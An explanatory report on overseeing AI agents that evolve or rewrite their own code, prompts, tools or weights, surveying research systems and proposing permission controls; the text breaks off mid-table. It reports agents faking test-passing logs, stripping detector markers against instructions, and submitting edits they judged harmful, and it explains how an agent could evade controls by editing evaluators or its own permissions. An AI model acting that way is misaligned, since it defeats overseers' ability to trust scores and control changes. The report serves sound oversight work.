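# Overseeing AI agents that evolve or modify themselves

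## What evolving and self-modifying agents are

An AI agent is software in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser and reading what they return. Most agents change only when a programmer changes them. An evolving agent changes through a search, in which a program makes altered copies of it, tests them and bases further copies on the better ones. A self-modifying agent writes its own changes. Many research systems do both, and researchers use "self-evolving" and "self-improving" loosely for all of these agents.

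*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines an agent as self-evolving if it uses its own experience to make lasting changes to its model, context, tools or structure, with the aim of doing better later. A chatbot that corrects itself during a conversation but starts the next one exactly as before has not evolved by this definition.

### A small agent and its parts

A coding assistant that fixes bugs for a software company might use a language model from an outside supplier and a prompt, which is a page of standing instructions. It has one tool that opens and edits files and another that runs the project's tests. A memory file holds notes from earlier jobs. A short control program connects these parts. It loads the notes, passes the bug report to the model, applies the model's proposed edit, runs the tests, and stops after three failed attempts.

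Each of these parts could change. The company could retrain the model on records of past jobs. The prompt could include a new instruction to run the tests before reporting success. The editing tool could get an undo function, or the agent could write a third tool that searches the code. The memory file grows by a note after each job. The control program could request three candidate fixes and keep the best, instead of requesting one as it does now.

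The configuration is everything that determines how the agent acts: its model, prompts, memory, tools and workflow. The scaffold is the part of the configuration outside the model's weights, which in this case is the prompt, the notes, the two tools and the control program. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It also separates the configuration from the agent's execution state, meaning the half-finished plan and the working text of the current job. The agent normally discards that state when the job ends, but a note in the memory file stays, and the control program loads it into every later job. A passing remark by the model therefore becomes part of the configuration once the agent saves it.

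### The update rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the changeable parts of an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W) and a single step of evolution as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| M | language model | the supplier's model, with its weights |
| mem | memory | the file of notes |
| T | tools | the file editor and the test runner |
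| W | workflow | the control program with its three attempts |
| τ | trajectory: the sequence of states and actions in one task | every file the agent opened, every edit, every test run |
| r | feedback, from outside or from the agent's own critique | "11 of 12 tests pass" |
| f | evolution function | whatever turns that experience into a change |
| θ′ | the components after the change | the same assistant with one more note |

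Suppose the assistant tries to fix a date-handling bug, but one test fails because the code ignores time zones. The trajectory τ records the attempt, and r records the failure. If f is a simple rule that prompts the model for a lesson and appends it to the notes, then θ′ differs from θ only in mem. A different f might rewrite the editing tool or retrain M. The next task starts from θ′, so repeated updates produce θ₁ from θ₀, θ₂ from θ₁, and so on.

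The tuple has no separate slot for the prompt. Gao and colleagues, whose formalism Shao and colleagues build on, group the prompt with memory under "context". The meaning of θ also differs between papers. Shao and colleagues use it broadly, and if the prompt is included, their θ is the configuration. Ren and colleagues use θ for the model's weights alone and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

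Designers choose f to maximise a sum of utilities over the tasks, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ). Shao and colleagues note that u is typically a function of performance, so the formula accounts for safety only if someone includes it in u or limits what f may change.

### The general loop

The update rule describes one agent as it moves from task to task. A search handles many agents at once, so it needs a genome, which is a configuration written in a form that the search can copy, alter and recombine. For the coding assistant, the genome could be a folder containing the prompt as a text file, the tools and control program as source code, and a line naming the model. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata, which separated the machinery that builds a thing from a description that the machinery can copy and vary.

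With a genome in hand, the search repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent. The search program picks an agent from those it has kept, often one with a good score.
2. Propose a change. A language model reads the parent's code and the records of its failed jobs, then writes an edit. In the example, it might propose the undo function.
3. Build the variant. The program applies the edit to a copy of the parent's genome and starts the result in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. A variant is one agent produced in this way from an earlier one. If the edit breaks the code, the attempt usually ends here.
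4. Test it. The variant goes through the evaluator, meaning the tests and scoring code that decide how good it is. For the assistant this could be sixty old bugs with known fixes.
5. Store or discard it. A variant that does well enough becomes available as a parent, and the loop returns to the start.

Designs differ most at the last step. In the simplest version, which Ren and colleagues give as a formula, a variant replaces its parent if a verifier accepts it, and otherwise the parent stays. Other systems keep a growing archive of past variants and their scores, and choose new parents from old entries.

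The loop's only information about what makes a good agent comes from the evaluator. If none of the sixty old bugs involves passwords, a variant that prints passwords into a log file scores as well as one that does not.

### Who makes the change

The loop leaves open who writes the edit and when, and an overseer's position depends a good deal on the answer.

In some systems, an outside program edits the agent. The agent needs no access to its own files, and the program that edits it does not change. Ren and colleagues cite ADAS, in which a separate algorithm searches possible agent designs for one that maximises a given score. AFlow, one of the systems that Shao and colleagues tested, searches workflows written as code. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more trials on branches that have scored well so far.

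In other systems, the agent edits itself between generations. The current version reads its own code and writes a patch, and the next version starts from the patched copy. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code, works this way. Because a patch can alter the code that writes patches, one change can make all later changes better or worse. For instance, a flaw in how the agent diagnoses its failures would affect every later patch.

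An agent may also edit its tools during a task. Live-SWE-agent starts from a minimal scaffold and extends it, mostly with new tools, while working on a software issue. An agent can therefore propose a tool, build it and use it for the first time within a single task, and the only check may be whether the tool ran without an error. Timing is one of the main axes of the survey by Gao and colleagues, which separates adaptation within a task from adaptation between tasks.

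These arrangements can be combined. For example, an outside program can choose parents and run tests while the agent writes the patches. The important difference for oversight is that there is a natural pause between generations, when a person or an automatic gate can stop a change before anyone relies on it, but no such pause within a task unless the designer builds one in.

### From proof to tests

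The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set the strictest condition for when a machine may change itself. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its rewards and costs, whatever its designers know about the environment, its own initial code, and a utility function u, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewriting program and an attempted proof. It is looking for a proof of one kind of statement, the target theorem:

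u(switch to the new program now) > u(do not switch).

When it finds one in time, it runs the rewriting program, which may replace everything, the proof searcher included.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of not switching. A machine that does not switch goes on searching, so this value already includes every better rewrite it might find later. A proof that switching has the higher value therefore also proves that switching now is better than waiting. The left-hand side, the value of switching, includes the consequences of any rewrites the new program later makes to itself. Schmidhuber concludes that a proof of the target theorem covers all the further self-modifications that the present one affects.

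The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. The requirement is unworkable for the coding assistant, because someone would have to write axioms that capture how a large language model responds to a changed prompt and how the company's programmers will phrase their next bug report. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a paper on that system from the AI company Sakana AI, calls the assumption of such proofs impractical. The system instead tries a change and checks its score on benchmark tests.

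Trial and error is the older approach. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules and tried them out. By Schmidhuber's account, which Ren and colleagues repeat, its success depended heavily on a user who judged the output and removed bad rules by hand. In Schmidhuber's work from 1994, machines undid self-modifications that had not made rewards come faster. Language models added a source of sensible proposals for changes. Earlier programs searched through low-level code or raw network weights, where almost every random change is useless.

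Replacing proof with tests gives up some guarantees. A proof holds for every future that the axioms allow, while a test score describes performance on the tested jobs and supports only a statistical guess about others. A proof also covers later self-modifications, but a benchmark measures only the current variant, not whether it will go on to write good patches. Sakana AI argues that better coding also means better self-improvement, since the agent is itself code. This is plausible but unproven. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, also a coding system, does not rely on this assumption and guides its search by estimating how well a variant's descendants will perform.

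Replacing proofs with benchmarks also removes resistance to cheating. A Gödel machine can extend a proof only through instructions that prevent it from inserting a false theorem. A benchmark has no comparable barrier, so a variant can raise its score without doing the work better, which is called objective hacking. Sakana AI reports that in one case its agent faked a log showing that tests had passed when they had never run.

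The Gödel machine's proof requirement does not by itself make it safe, because its guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function u. If u leaves out the privacy of the company's customers, the machine can prove that a rewrite that sacrifices their privacy is worthwhile, and will then adopt it. Tests can likewise approve a harmful rewrite if they leave out something that matters.

### How far such systems have come

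Most of the self-improving agents described in Ren and colleagues' 2026 survey are still prototypes, although the survey opens with the claim that such agents are "moving from research prototypes to deployed systems". Self-modification is most extensive in software engineering, where the agent is itself software and where compilers and tests give quick feedback. The leading examples in that field (the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Live-SWE-agent) are research systems with results on coding benchmarks. Across all the fields in the survey, agents usually run in a sandbox or another controlled environment that limits the harm from failures.

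Agents that act in the outside world are easier to find among those that change in narrower ways. AutoRT used foundation models to propose instructions for fleets of robots in real buildings and collected the robots' experience for later training. Some web agents carry notes from one browsing session to the next. Many familiar coding agents do not qualify as evolving or self-modifying. Ren and colleagues class SWE-agent and Agentless as not self-improving because they may try repeatedly within a task but by default keep nothing afterwards.

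According to both surveys, full autonomy is still some way off. Gao and colleagues call evolution without human intervention "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm". Ren and colleagues describe open-ended recursive self-improvement as a grand challenge and say that present systems work within objectives and benchmarks that people define. The claim about deployment is best read as describing a trend, not as evidence that agents which rewrite their whole scaffold are in common use.

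### What an approval covers

Suppose the company's safety team tests the coding assistant for a month, approves it, and lets it keep updating itself. After two hundred jobs, the memory file has two hundred new notes and the agent has rewritten its editing tool six times. The programmers are now using θ₂₀₀, which f produced from trajectories that did not exist when the team approved θ₀.

Shao and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of safety research, which tests a "static snapshot" of a model. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution", and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings may start to offer refunds that nobody has requested, even if every entry in its memory is accurate. Persistence also makes attacks worse. Ren and colleagues point out that a one-off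 prompt injection, text planted to hijack a model, can become a lasting vulnerability if the agent saves its effects in memory or in a tool. They also say that any update to the model's weights invalidates earlier safety bounds and requires new adversarial testing.

The original approval still has some value. A variant shares most of its parts with its parent, and if the system records its lineage, the chain of parents and changes behind it, a reviewer can see what has changed. But the evidence from the first month loses value with each update, at a rate that nobody knows in advance and that depends on what f may alter. The safety team could review f itself, along with the evaluator and the permissions around them. Ren and colleagues favour a shift of this kind, from the static agent to the mechanism that drives its evolution. That mechanism is harder to approve, because the team must vouch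 for configurations that f has yet to produce, from jobs that nobody has yet submitted. The Gödel machine required a proof for claims that broad.

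## Deciding what the agent may change

The less an update rule may alter, the fewer future configurations an approval has to cover. Whoever runs the coding assistant therefore needs a list of protected parts, which neither the agent nor the search may edit. The drawback is that the search cannot improve these parts.

The components below are ordered roughly from least to most risky. The order is a judgement based mainly on how many later checks a bad edit could weaken.

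### Prompts, memory, tools and workflow

A prompt is easy to change and read, but small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which agents rewrote their own code, including a prompt for predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. One version predicted acceptance for 25% of the papers, with 63% accuracy. Eleven generations later, another predicted acceptance for 94%, with 52% accuracy. In its notes, the agent attributed the problem to phrases such as "critical yet fair", which few people reviewing the prompt would have questioned. A prompt may also contain prohibitions, and an agent with write access to the whole file can delete them.

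Memory lets an agent reuse what it has learned. Without being told to, agents in the same search built a file of dated notes on which versions had done well and why. The notes mixed measured scores with guesses about causes, and later versions read both. In the coding assistant, a new note affects the next job before any evaluator has tested it.

New tools add abilities, but they are programs that run with whatever access the agent has. The coding assistant's test runner needs special care because it also checks the agent's work. If the agent can rewrite it, the message "all tests pass" is no longer evidence that the code works. An undo function in the file editor carries much less risk.

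Changing the workflow can improve results quickly, for example by having the assistant request three candidate fixes instead of one. But the same control program contains the rule that stops the assistant after three failed attempts, so an agent that is allowed to edit the program can also remove this limit on its own spending.

### The procedure that proposes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept one step, planning improvements, outside the agent's control. A fixed program showed a language model the agent's code and the log of a failed job, and asked for one plan to improve the agent's coding ability. The agent then carried out the plan. Zhang and colleagues point out that Sakana AI's assumption that better coding brings better self-improvement is unlikely to hold in other fields. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers does not get better at rewriting its own code as a result.

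Their alternative is the hyperagent, which combines two agents in one editable Python program. The task agent does the job that the evaluator scores. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code, so it can change how it makes later edits. At the start, the task agent made a single call to a language model and returned the answer. The meta agent had a command shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It could also see earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left. The rest of the search followed the general loop, with an archive that kept every copy that ran.

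An appendix to the paper lists what the agents could edit:

| Component | Could the agent edit it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the parsing of answers | Yes |
| Tools and error handling | Yes |
| Memory and the agent's own logging | Yes |
| Control flow, number of model calls, retries | Yes, within a time limit per iteration |
| The meta agent's own code | Yes |
| Parent selection | No, except in one separate trial |
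| Evaluator and task data | No |
| Underlying language model | No |
| Number of iterations in the whole search | No |

Zhang and colleagues fixed the last four rows for safety, to prevent gaming of the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

Making the meta agent editable made a large difference outside coding. Over 100 iterations, median test accuracy in paper review rose from 0.0 to 0.710. In a robotics task, where the agent writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. With the initial meta agent held fixed, the same search reached only 0.0 in paper review and 0.213 in robotics. Removing the archive also stopped most of the progress. The starting score of 0.0 in paper review exaggerates the improvement, since the first agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format.

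Fixed procedures did better when people wrote them for the task. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers customised by hand scored 0.590 in paper review and 0.348 in robotics, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents. On a coding benchmark, hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the original machine's published scores rose from 0.142 to 0.307. An editable meta agent therefore saved the work of customising the procedure for each field, but these results do not show that it beats a good fixed procedure.

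### Whether better self-improvement transfers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a meta agent had become better at improving agents in general. Their measure is improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M, which stays fixed during the test, makes up to k new task agents, starting from a task agent A. If A* is the new agent with the best validation score, and s is the score on test tasks, then

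imp@k = s(A*) − s(A).

Hyperagents from the paper review and robotics runs were tested on a new task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each condition had five runs of 50 iterations.

| What the researchers transferred | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: initial task agent and meta agent | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
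| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0–0.010 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. The researchers attribute it to general habits the meta agents had acquired, such as recording scores and consulting notes on earlier attempts. One agent had also written a check for lopsided predictions. The check found a version that accepted 99% of papers, and a correction then raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

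Here too, the initial agent scored zero because it did not produce the required format, so some of the 0.630 comes just from getting the format right. After 200 iterations of self-modification, hyperagents that started from transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Transfer helped early in the search, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score.

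Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". All the gains came on fixed tasks, with a frozen language model and a fixed evaluation, and they levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

Oversight becomes harder because a single review of the procedure that proposes changes is no longer enough. The benchmark measures the task agent, so a fault in the meta agent may show up only in the quality of its descendants. If good behaviors transfer from one task to another, bad ones presumably can too.

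### Parent selection

An agent that sets the rule for selecting parents controls which changes survive. It could favour its own descendants or keep drawing on a variant that reviewers distrust. In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues let the newest agent in the archive choose the next parents and rewrite the selection method. Selection was random at first, but within a few iterations the agents in every run had devised a rule that adds a bonus for parents with few children, much like a classic algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems.

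The editable rule for parent selection reached an average test score of 0.491 over paper review and robotics, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule the researchers wrote by hand. With five runs of each, none of the differences was significant. On this evidence, preventing the agent from changing parent selection does not measurably lower test scores.

### The evaluator

A score is evidence of good work only if the agent cannot set it. An agent that is allowed to edit its own tests can easily raise its score by deleting a hard one. Scores from before and after such an edit would also measure different things, so the search could no longer compare new variants with old ones.

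The argument against keeping some parts fixed is that it limits how much the agent can improve. For example, a test made of sixty old bugs can't show which of two coding assistants is better if both fix all sixty. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their runs may have levelled off because the tasks and evaluation signal were fixed, and they suggest an editable evaluation process for future work.

Their results support the cap for the proposing procedure, at least where people had designed that procedure for a different job, but not for parent selection. No agent could edit the evaluator in any of the reported trials. The frozen language model could equally have caused the plateau.

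A second experiment shows that improvement can continue for a while under a fixed evaluator. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter model write changes to its own weights over five generations, with each edited model writing the next edit. In each generation, eight sessions each produced one candidate. An outside program accepted the best candidate only if it beat the current model on a "gate" of 500 maths problems that the model could not read. The program accepted one edit in each of the first four generations and none in the fifth. Accuracy rose by 2.50 percentage points on the gate and by 1.45 on a separate test set.

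That experiment also shows that a fixed evaluator can be too lenient. Each problem had four answers, so the 0.10-point gain that justified the third edit was two answers in 2,000. The gain was larger on the gate than on the test set, as one would expect when a search repeatedly picks the best of eight candidates on the same problems.

Neither side needs the evaluator to stay the same. The company can protect it from the agent and still add new bugs when the old ones become too easy, as long as it rescores the stored variants. Zhang and colleagues recommend refreshing evaluation protocols periodically. They also warn that a system will optimise for any bias in its benchmark, as their paper-review agents would for the prejudices of past reviewers. That is a reason for people, rather than the agent, to revise the tests. The remaining drawback is that the tests can become too easy faster than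 people write new ones.

### Logs and permissions

An agent can learn from its own logs, and some hyperagents wrote useful programs for tracking their scores. But if the agent can edit the only log, a reviewer cannot reconstruct a failure or tell a real test run from the kind of fake Sakana AI found.

Permissions come next because they control access to everything above. An agent that can change its own permissions can reach every protected part in two steps, first granting itself access and then making the edit. There is no good reason to leave permissions open to the search, even though a long-running agent might save time by granting itself access to a folder it needs.

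### Model weights

A change to the weights can affect everything the agent does, and reading the change does not reveal its effects. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a 27-billion-parameter model from the open Qwen3.5 family had improved itself by editing its own weights. The model received its graded answers to practice maths problems and worked in a Python session where it could read and replace its weights. It could request up to twenty runs of itself to inspect its internal states or to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The framework blocked the usual training methods, so every new value came from code the model wrote.

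Under the first protocol, the model alone decided whether to submit an edit. It withdrew one in its first session and submitted one in its second, which raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 58.3% (p = 0.038). Under the second protocol, the framework tested the edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Two of the submitted edits raised held-out accuracy significantly, by 6.6 and 4.0 points. According to an automated news report, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the third edit's gain of 0.5 points was not significant, and the model had submitted nothing in two earlier sessions. The report also found no independent replication.

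In Fan and colleagues' study, each of the eight sessions began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on each other. They emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions, but this depends partly on the order in which the edits happened to arrive. Zhang and Li built each edit on the previous one and saw smaller gains.

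The three smaller models in the family all failed:

- **2 billion parameters:** about 90% of its code runs failed, and it made no edit. At one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".
- **4 billion:** its edited versions solved none of the problems in 17 tests, while the unedited model solved 40–50%. It went on to change up to 240 weight matrices and vectors, and withdrew everything only at the end.
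- **9 billion:** it concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, and submitted them anyway. Held-out accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

The last case is the most useful for an overseer because the model had both access to its weights and the authority to accept its own edit. An outside gate like Zhang and Li's would have rejected that edit. Zhang and Li also limited the size of each edit to a tenth of the magnitude of the matrix it changed.

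Even the 27-billion-parameter model edited more than necessary. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, and the copy then solved nothing. The model found and repaired the damaged matrix, but also altered 19 healthy ones. The repaired copy scored 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It would have scored 55.0% if the model had changed only the damaged matrix.

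Fan and colleagues argue that people can read such edits and take them back "like a commit", a recorded change to software. A company can take an edit back if it keeps the old weights, but being able to read the edit is less useful than it sounds. Their best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, which is easy to read but doesn't show how the model will now treat a customer's password. They measured accuracy and whether answers finished, not safety, though they call for a safety evaluation and a person's confirmation before use.

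### How to enforce protection

A list of protected parts only works if something outside the agent blocks edits to them. Zhang and colleagues ran agent-written code in Docker containers, which restrict what a program can see of the machine. The containers had a limited workspace, no general access to outside networks, and caps on time, memory and computing power. The agents could not access the test tasks, and the researchers logged every prompt, tool call and code change. They add that withholding the tests does not stop an agent from gaming its training score, and that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible as systems grow more capable and change faster than people can audit them.

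The company can protect the coding assistant with ordinary features of an operating system:

The agent and the evaluator run under separate user accounts, and the evaluator's account owns the scoring code. If the agent tries to write to that code, the system returns an error regardless of what the model intended. This protection fails if the agent has administrator rights or can control the software that runs the containers.

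A **read-only mount** makes a folder visible inside a container but rejects every attempt to write to it. It suits files that the agent must read but not change, such as the test runner. Held-out tests should not be mounted at all, because an agent that can read the answers can cheat. A read-only mount also doesn't protect the scoring function if the evaluator loads a variant's Python code into its own process, because that code can replace the function in memory. The evaluator should run the variant as a separate process and score only its output.

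**External logs.** The agent sends its model calls through a small program outside the container. The program records them where the agent's account cannot edit or delete anything. The agent can still keep its own notes, but reviewers do not rely on them.

**Limits on network and spending.** The same outside program can allow connections to the model supplier and block all others. It should also hold the supplier's access key and enforce the budget, because the agent can edit a budget written into the control program.

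An instruction not to edit a file is much weaker than any of these. The model may overlook it, misread it or follow conflicting text in a bug report. Sakana AI reports that one agent removed markers that a detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The risk grows when a search produces many variants. If each new variant had an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one breach in 200 variants would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If breaking the rule also raises the score, selection will favour the variants that break it.

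The weight-editing experiment relied on the models to behave well. The Python session ran under the same user account as the framework, and nothing prevented it from reading files elsewhere on the machine, possibly including the undamaged weights. Fan and colleagues therefore had to check all 573 code runs from nine sessions afterwards. They found no run that had opened a weight file or a held-out problem, though the smallest model had loaded one of the framework's own modules and created an empty folder beside it. Denying the session permission to read those files would have ruled out such access in advance and spared them most of the checking.

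Permissions cannot express every rule, however. The same framework blocked any edit to the model's output layer, which a program can recognise by name. The framework's instructions also prohibited the model from making itself stop thinking early regardless of the problem. No simple check on a matrix can detect an edit with that effect, so rules about behaviour still need instructions and tests.

### Permissions for the coding assistant

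The table below applies these points to the coding assistant. It lists the procedure that writes patches as protected, because a fixed procedure has done about as well in coding as an editable one. It also lists parent selection as protected, because letting the agent change it has shown no benefit. "Propose" means that the agent may edit a copy in the sandbox, but a different account controls whether the copy goes into use. The model's name needs protection too, since changing that one line of the genome replaces all the weights.

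| Part | What the agent may do | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | Read and add | Size limit; an outside process saves every version |
| Working advice in the prompt | Propose | Only the release account can write to the live copy |
| Prohibitions in the prompt | Read | Separate file, which the outside program adds to each model call |
| File editor and new tools | Propose | Sandbox without customer data or general network access |
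| Test runner | Run | Read-only mount |
| Control program | Propose | Time limit and budget sit outside the program |
| Procedure that writes patches | Read | Read-only mount |
| Parent selection | Nothing | Runs under the search account |
| Sixty old bugs used in the search | Read the reports and its own results | Known fixes and scoring code stay under the evaluator's account |
| Held-out tests | Nothing | Not mounted in the agent's container |
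| Official logs | Nothing directly; the outside program records its calls | Separate storage without edit or delete rights for the agent |
| Permissions, access keys and budget | Nothing | Administrator account outside the container |
| Model name and weights | Use the model | The outside program accepts calls to one approved version only |

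## How the search changes agents, and why diversity matters

Permissions determine which parts of an agent may change. Within those limits, the search produces variants and chooses which ones to build on. These choices affect how fast the agent improves and how many different agents a safety team has to understand.

### A genome small enough to read

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved small pipelines that write Python functions, with every model running on one laptop. A pipeline starts with a generator, a language model that writes a first attempt. An executor, an ordinary program, runs the attempt against tests. If the tests fail, a second model, the refiner, uses the error message to try to repair the code. Some pipelines also have an analyser, a model that explains the error before the refiner starts. The executor, the refiner and any analyser make up a stage. A pipeline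 has one to three stages, each stage makes up to three attempts, and the pipeline stops as soon as the code passes.

The genome lists these choices. For each model call, it specifies one of three models (with 1, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters), one prompt from a short fixed set, and a temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For each stage, it specifies the maximum number of attempts and an identifying number, which the search uses to match corresponding stages in two genomes.

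A search cannot find an agent that its genome cannot describe. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, the best evolved pipeline solved 98.2 on average. A 3-billion-parameter model specialised for code solved 133.6 on its own, with one try at each problem. McAndrews used that model only for comparison and left it off the list of models the search could choose from, so the search could not make the most useful change, switching to that model, however long it ran.

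Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, use a richer genome that describes a team of agents:

C = (G, {Aᵢ}, V_in, V_out), with Aᵢ = (bᵢ, pᵢ, Γᵢ).

G is a loop-free graph that shows which agents pass their output to which others. Each agent Aᵢ has a language model bᵢ, a prompt pᵢ and a set of tools Γᵢ. V_in lists the agents that receive the task, and V_out lists those that deliver the answer. The genome is structured text, and a small fixed program reads it and runs the team. At least 96.8% of the teams that EvoMAS generated ran without a structural or runtime failure. For MAS-GPT, an earlier system in which a model writes the whole team as a program, the figure was 1.2% on one set of software tasks. The format that makes EvoMAS more reliable also narrows its search, because a configuration names the tools an agent may use but does not contain their code.

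### From two parents to one child

McAndrews's search has a population of 20 genomes, the variants from which it can currently choose parents. The two best pass unchanged into the next generation. To fill each of the other 18 places, the search chooses parents by tournament, drawing three genomes at random and taking the best one. If all scores differ, the top genome wins 15% of tournaments, the tenth wins about 4%, and the bottom two cannot win.

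Suppose two tournaments produce the parents below. The family is invented, but it ends with the best pipeline that the searches found.

| Part of the genome | Parent A | Parent B | Child after crossover | Descendant after two mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, from B | Qwen |
| Analyser | None | None | None | Llama, 3 billion |
| Refiner | Llama, 3 billion | Gemma, 1 billion | Llama, from A | Llama |
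| Attempts | 2 | 1 | 2, from A | 3 |

**Crossover** combines the parents. The child gets its generator, including the prompt and temperature, from one parent chosen by coin flip. For each stage that both parents have, it gets one parent's version, chosen by another coin flip. The child always inherits a stage found only in the fitter parent, and has a 30% chance of inheriting one found only in the weaker parent.

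**Mutation** then changes the child at random in up to seven ways. The search has a 30% chance of picking a new prompt, 25% of swapping a model, 20% of adjusting a temperature, 18% of removing a part, 10% of changing the number of attempts, 5% of adding an analyser and 4% of adding a stage. At those rates, roughly 28% of children would have no mutations. In the invented family, one mutation adds an analyser and a later one raises the number of attempts.

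**Selection** begins with a test on 25 problems. In its search, the real pipeline solved 21, for a score of 0.84. The search subtracts 0.02 for each of the pipeline's four components, so its fitness was 0.76. An extra component therefore has to raise the score by the equivalent of half a problem to offset its penalty.

Of the three searches that McAndrews completed, two ended with the plain loop of generator, executor and refiner that he had already built by hand. The third added the analyser. That pipeline solved 98.2 problems, against 94.0 for the best hand-built one, but the difference is about one standard deviation and McAndrews does not count it as an improvement. His search also favours simple pipelines, because it removes parts twice as often as it adds them and penalises each part it keeps. He introduced the penalty to stop pipelines from growing, which had made him cut short an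 early run. The experiment used only 20 genomes and three small models, so it does not show that larger searches would fail too. But a company that only lets its search rearrange existing parts may get back the design its engineers started with.

### When a language model proposes the change

McAndrews's mutations are blind, so the search may lower a temperature when the fault lies in a prompt. In most recent systems, a language model reads the evidence and then writes the change, as in the general loop. The model can also perform a crossover, in which it reads two or more parents and combines their ideas, as *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes for evolving programs.

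In EvoMAS, a mutation may change only one type of component at a time, such as the prompts or the links between agents. This also helps a reviewer attribute a change in behaviour to one type of edit. A crossover takes the whole communication graph from one parent, so that the links still fit together, and mixes prompts, models and tools from both. On reasoning tasks, half of the mutations the model chose rewrote prompts, while on tasks that depend on splitting up a problem, 42% changed the graph. Some evolved teams had about 70% fewer agents than the designs the search started from.

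Hu and colleagues also checked whether the gains came only from using more computing power. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, EvoMAS resolved 79.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects. A single agent that kept trying until it had used the same number of tokens resolved 71.4%, so the arrangement of the team accounts for some of the gain. But EvoMAS is awkward to oversee because it runs a new search for each task and immediately uses the winning configuration, without the pause between generations in which a person could stop it. A language model acting as judge picks the winner.

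### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the most open-ended genome in this section, since it consists of the agent's own Python code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start from one simple coding agent. It has a prompt, a command shell and an editing tool that can only display or overwrite a whole file. The search then runs 80 rounds, each of which tries to make one new agent:

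1. **Choose a parent.** The search draws an agent from the archive by a formula explained below. The archive is also the population, because every stored agent remains eligible unless it has a perfect score.
2. **Find a weakness.** This is the fixed planning step that the agent cannot edit. The planner is a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which phrases its plan as a software issue. It also sees the benchmark's hidden tests for the task that the parent failed, so the plan could leak answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and the agents' changes by hand and found no sign of this.
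3. **Write the change.** The parent treats the issue as a coding job and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. **Test the new agent in stages.** On SWE-bench it first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 140 further tasks.
5. **Store it or discard it.** The archive accepts any agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. About half of the new agents on SWE-bench met this condition.

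The formula in the first step balances an agent's score against how often the search has already built on it. If αᵢ is the share of tasks that agent i solves and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code, then

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))),

wᵢ = sᵢ / (1 + nᵢ),

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

The first line turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that rises fastest around a score of 0.5. The second divides that number by one plus the number of children. The third scales the weights so that the selection chances add up to 100%. For an archive of three agents, the chances are:

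| Score | Working children | s | Weight w | Chance of selection | Chance if children did not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 22% | 61% |
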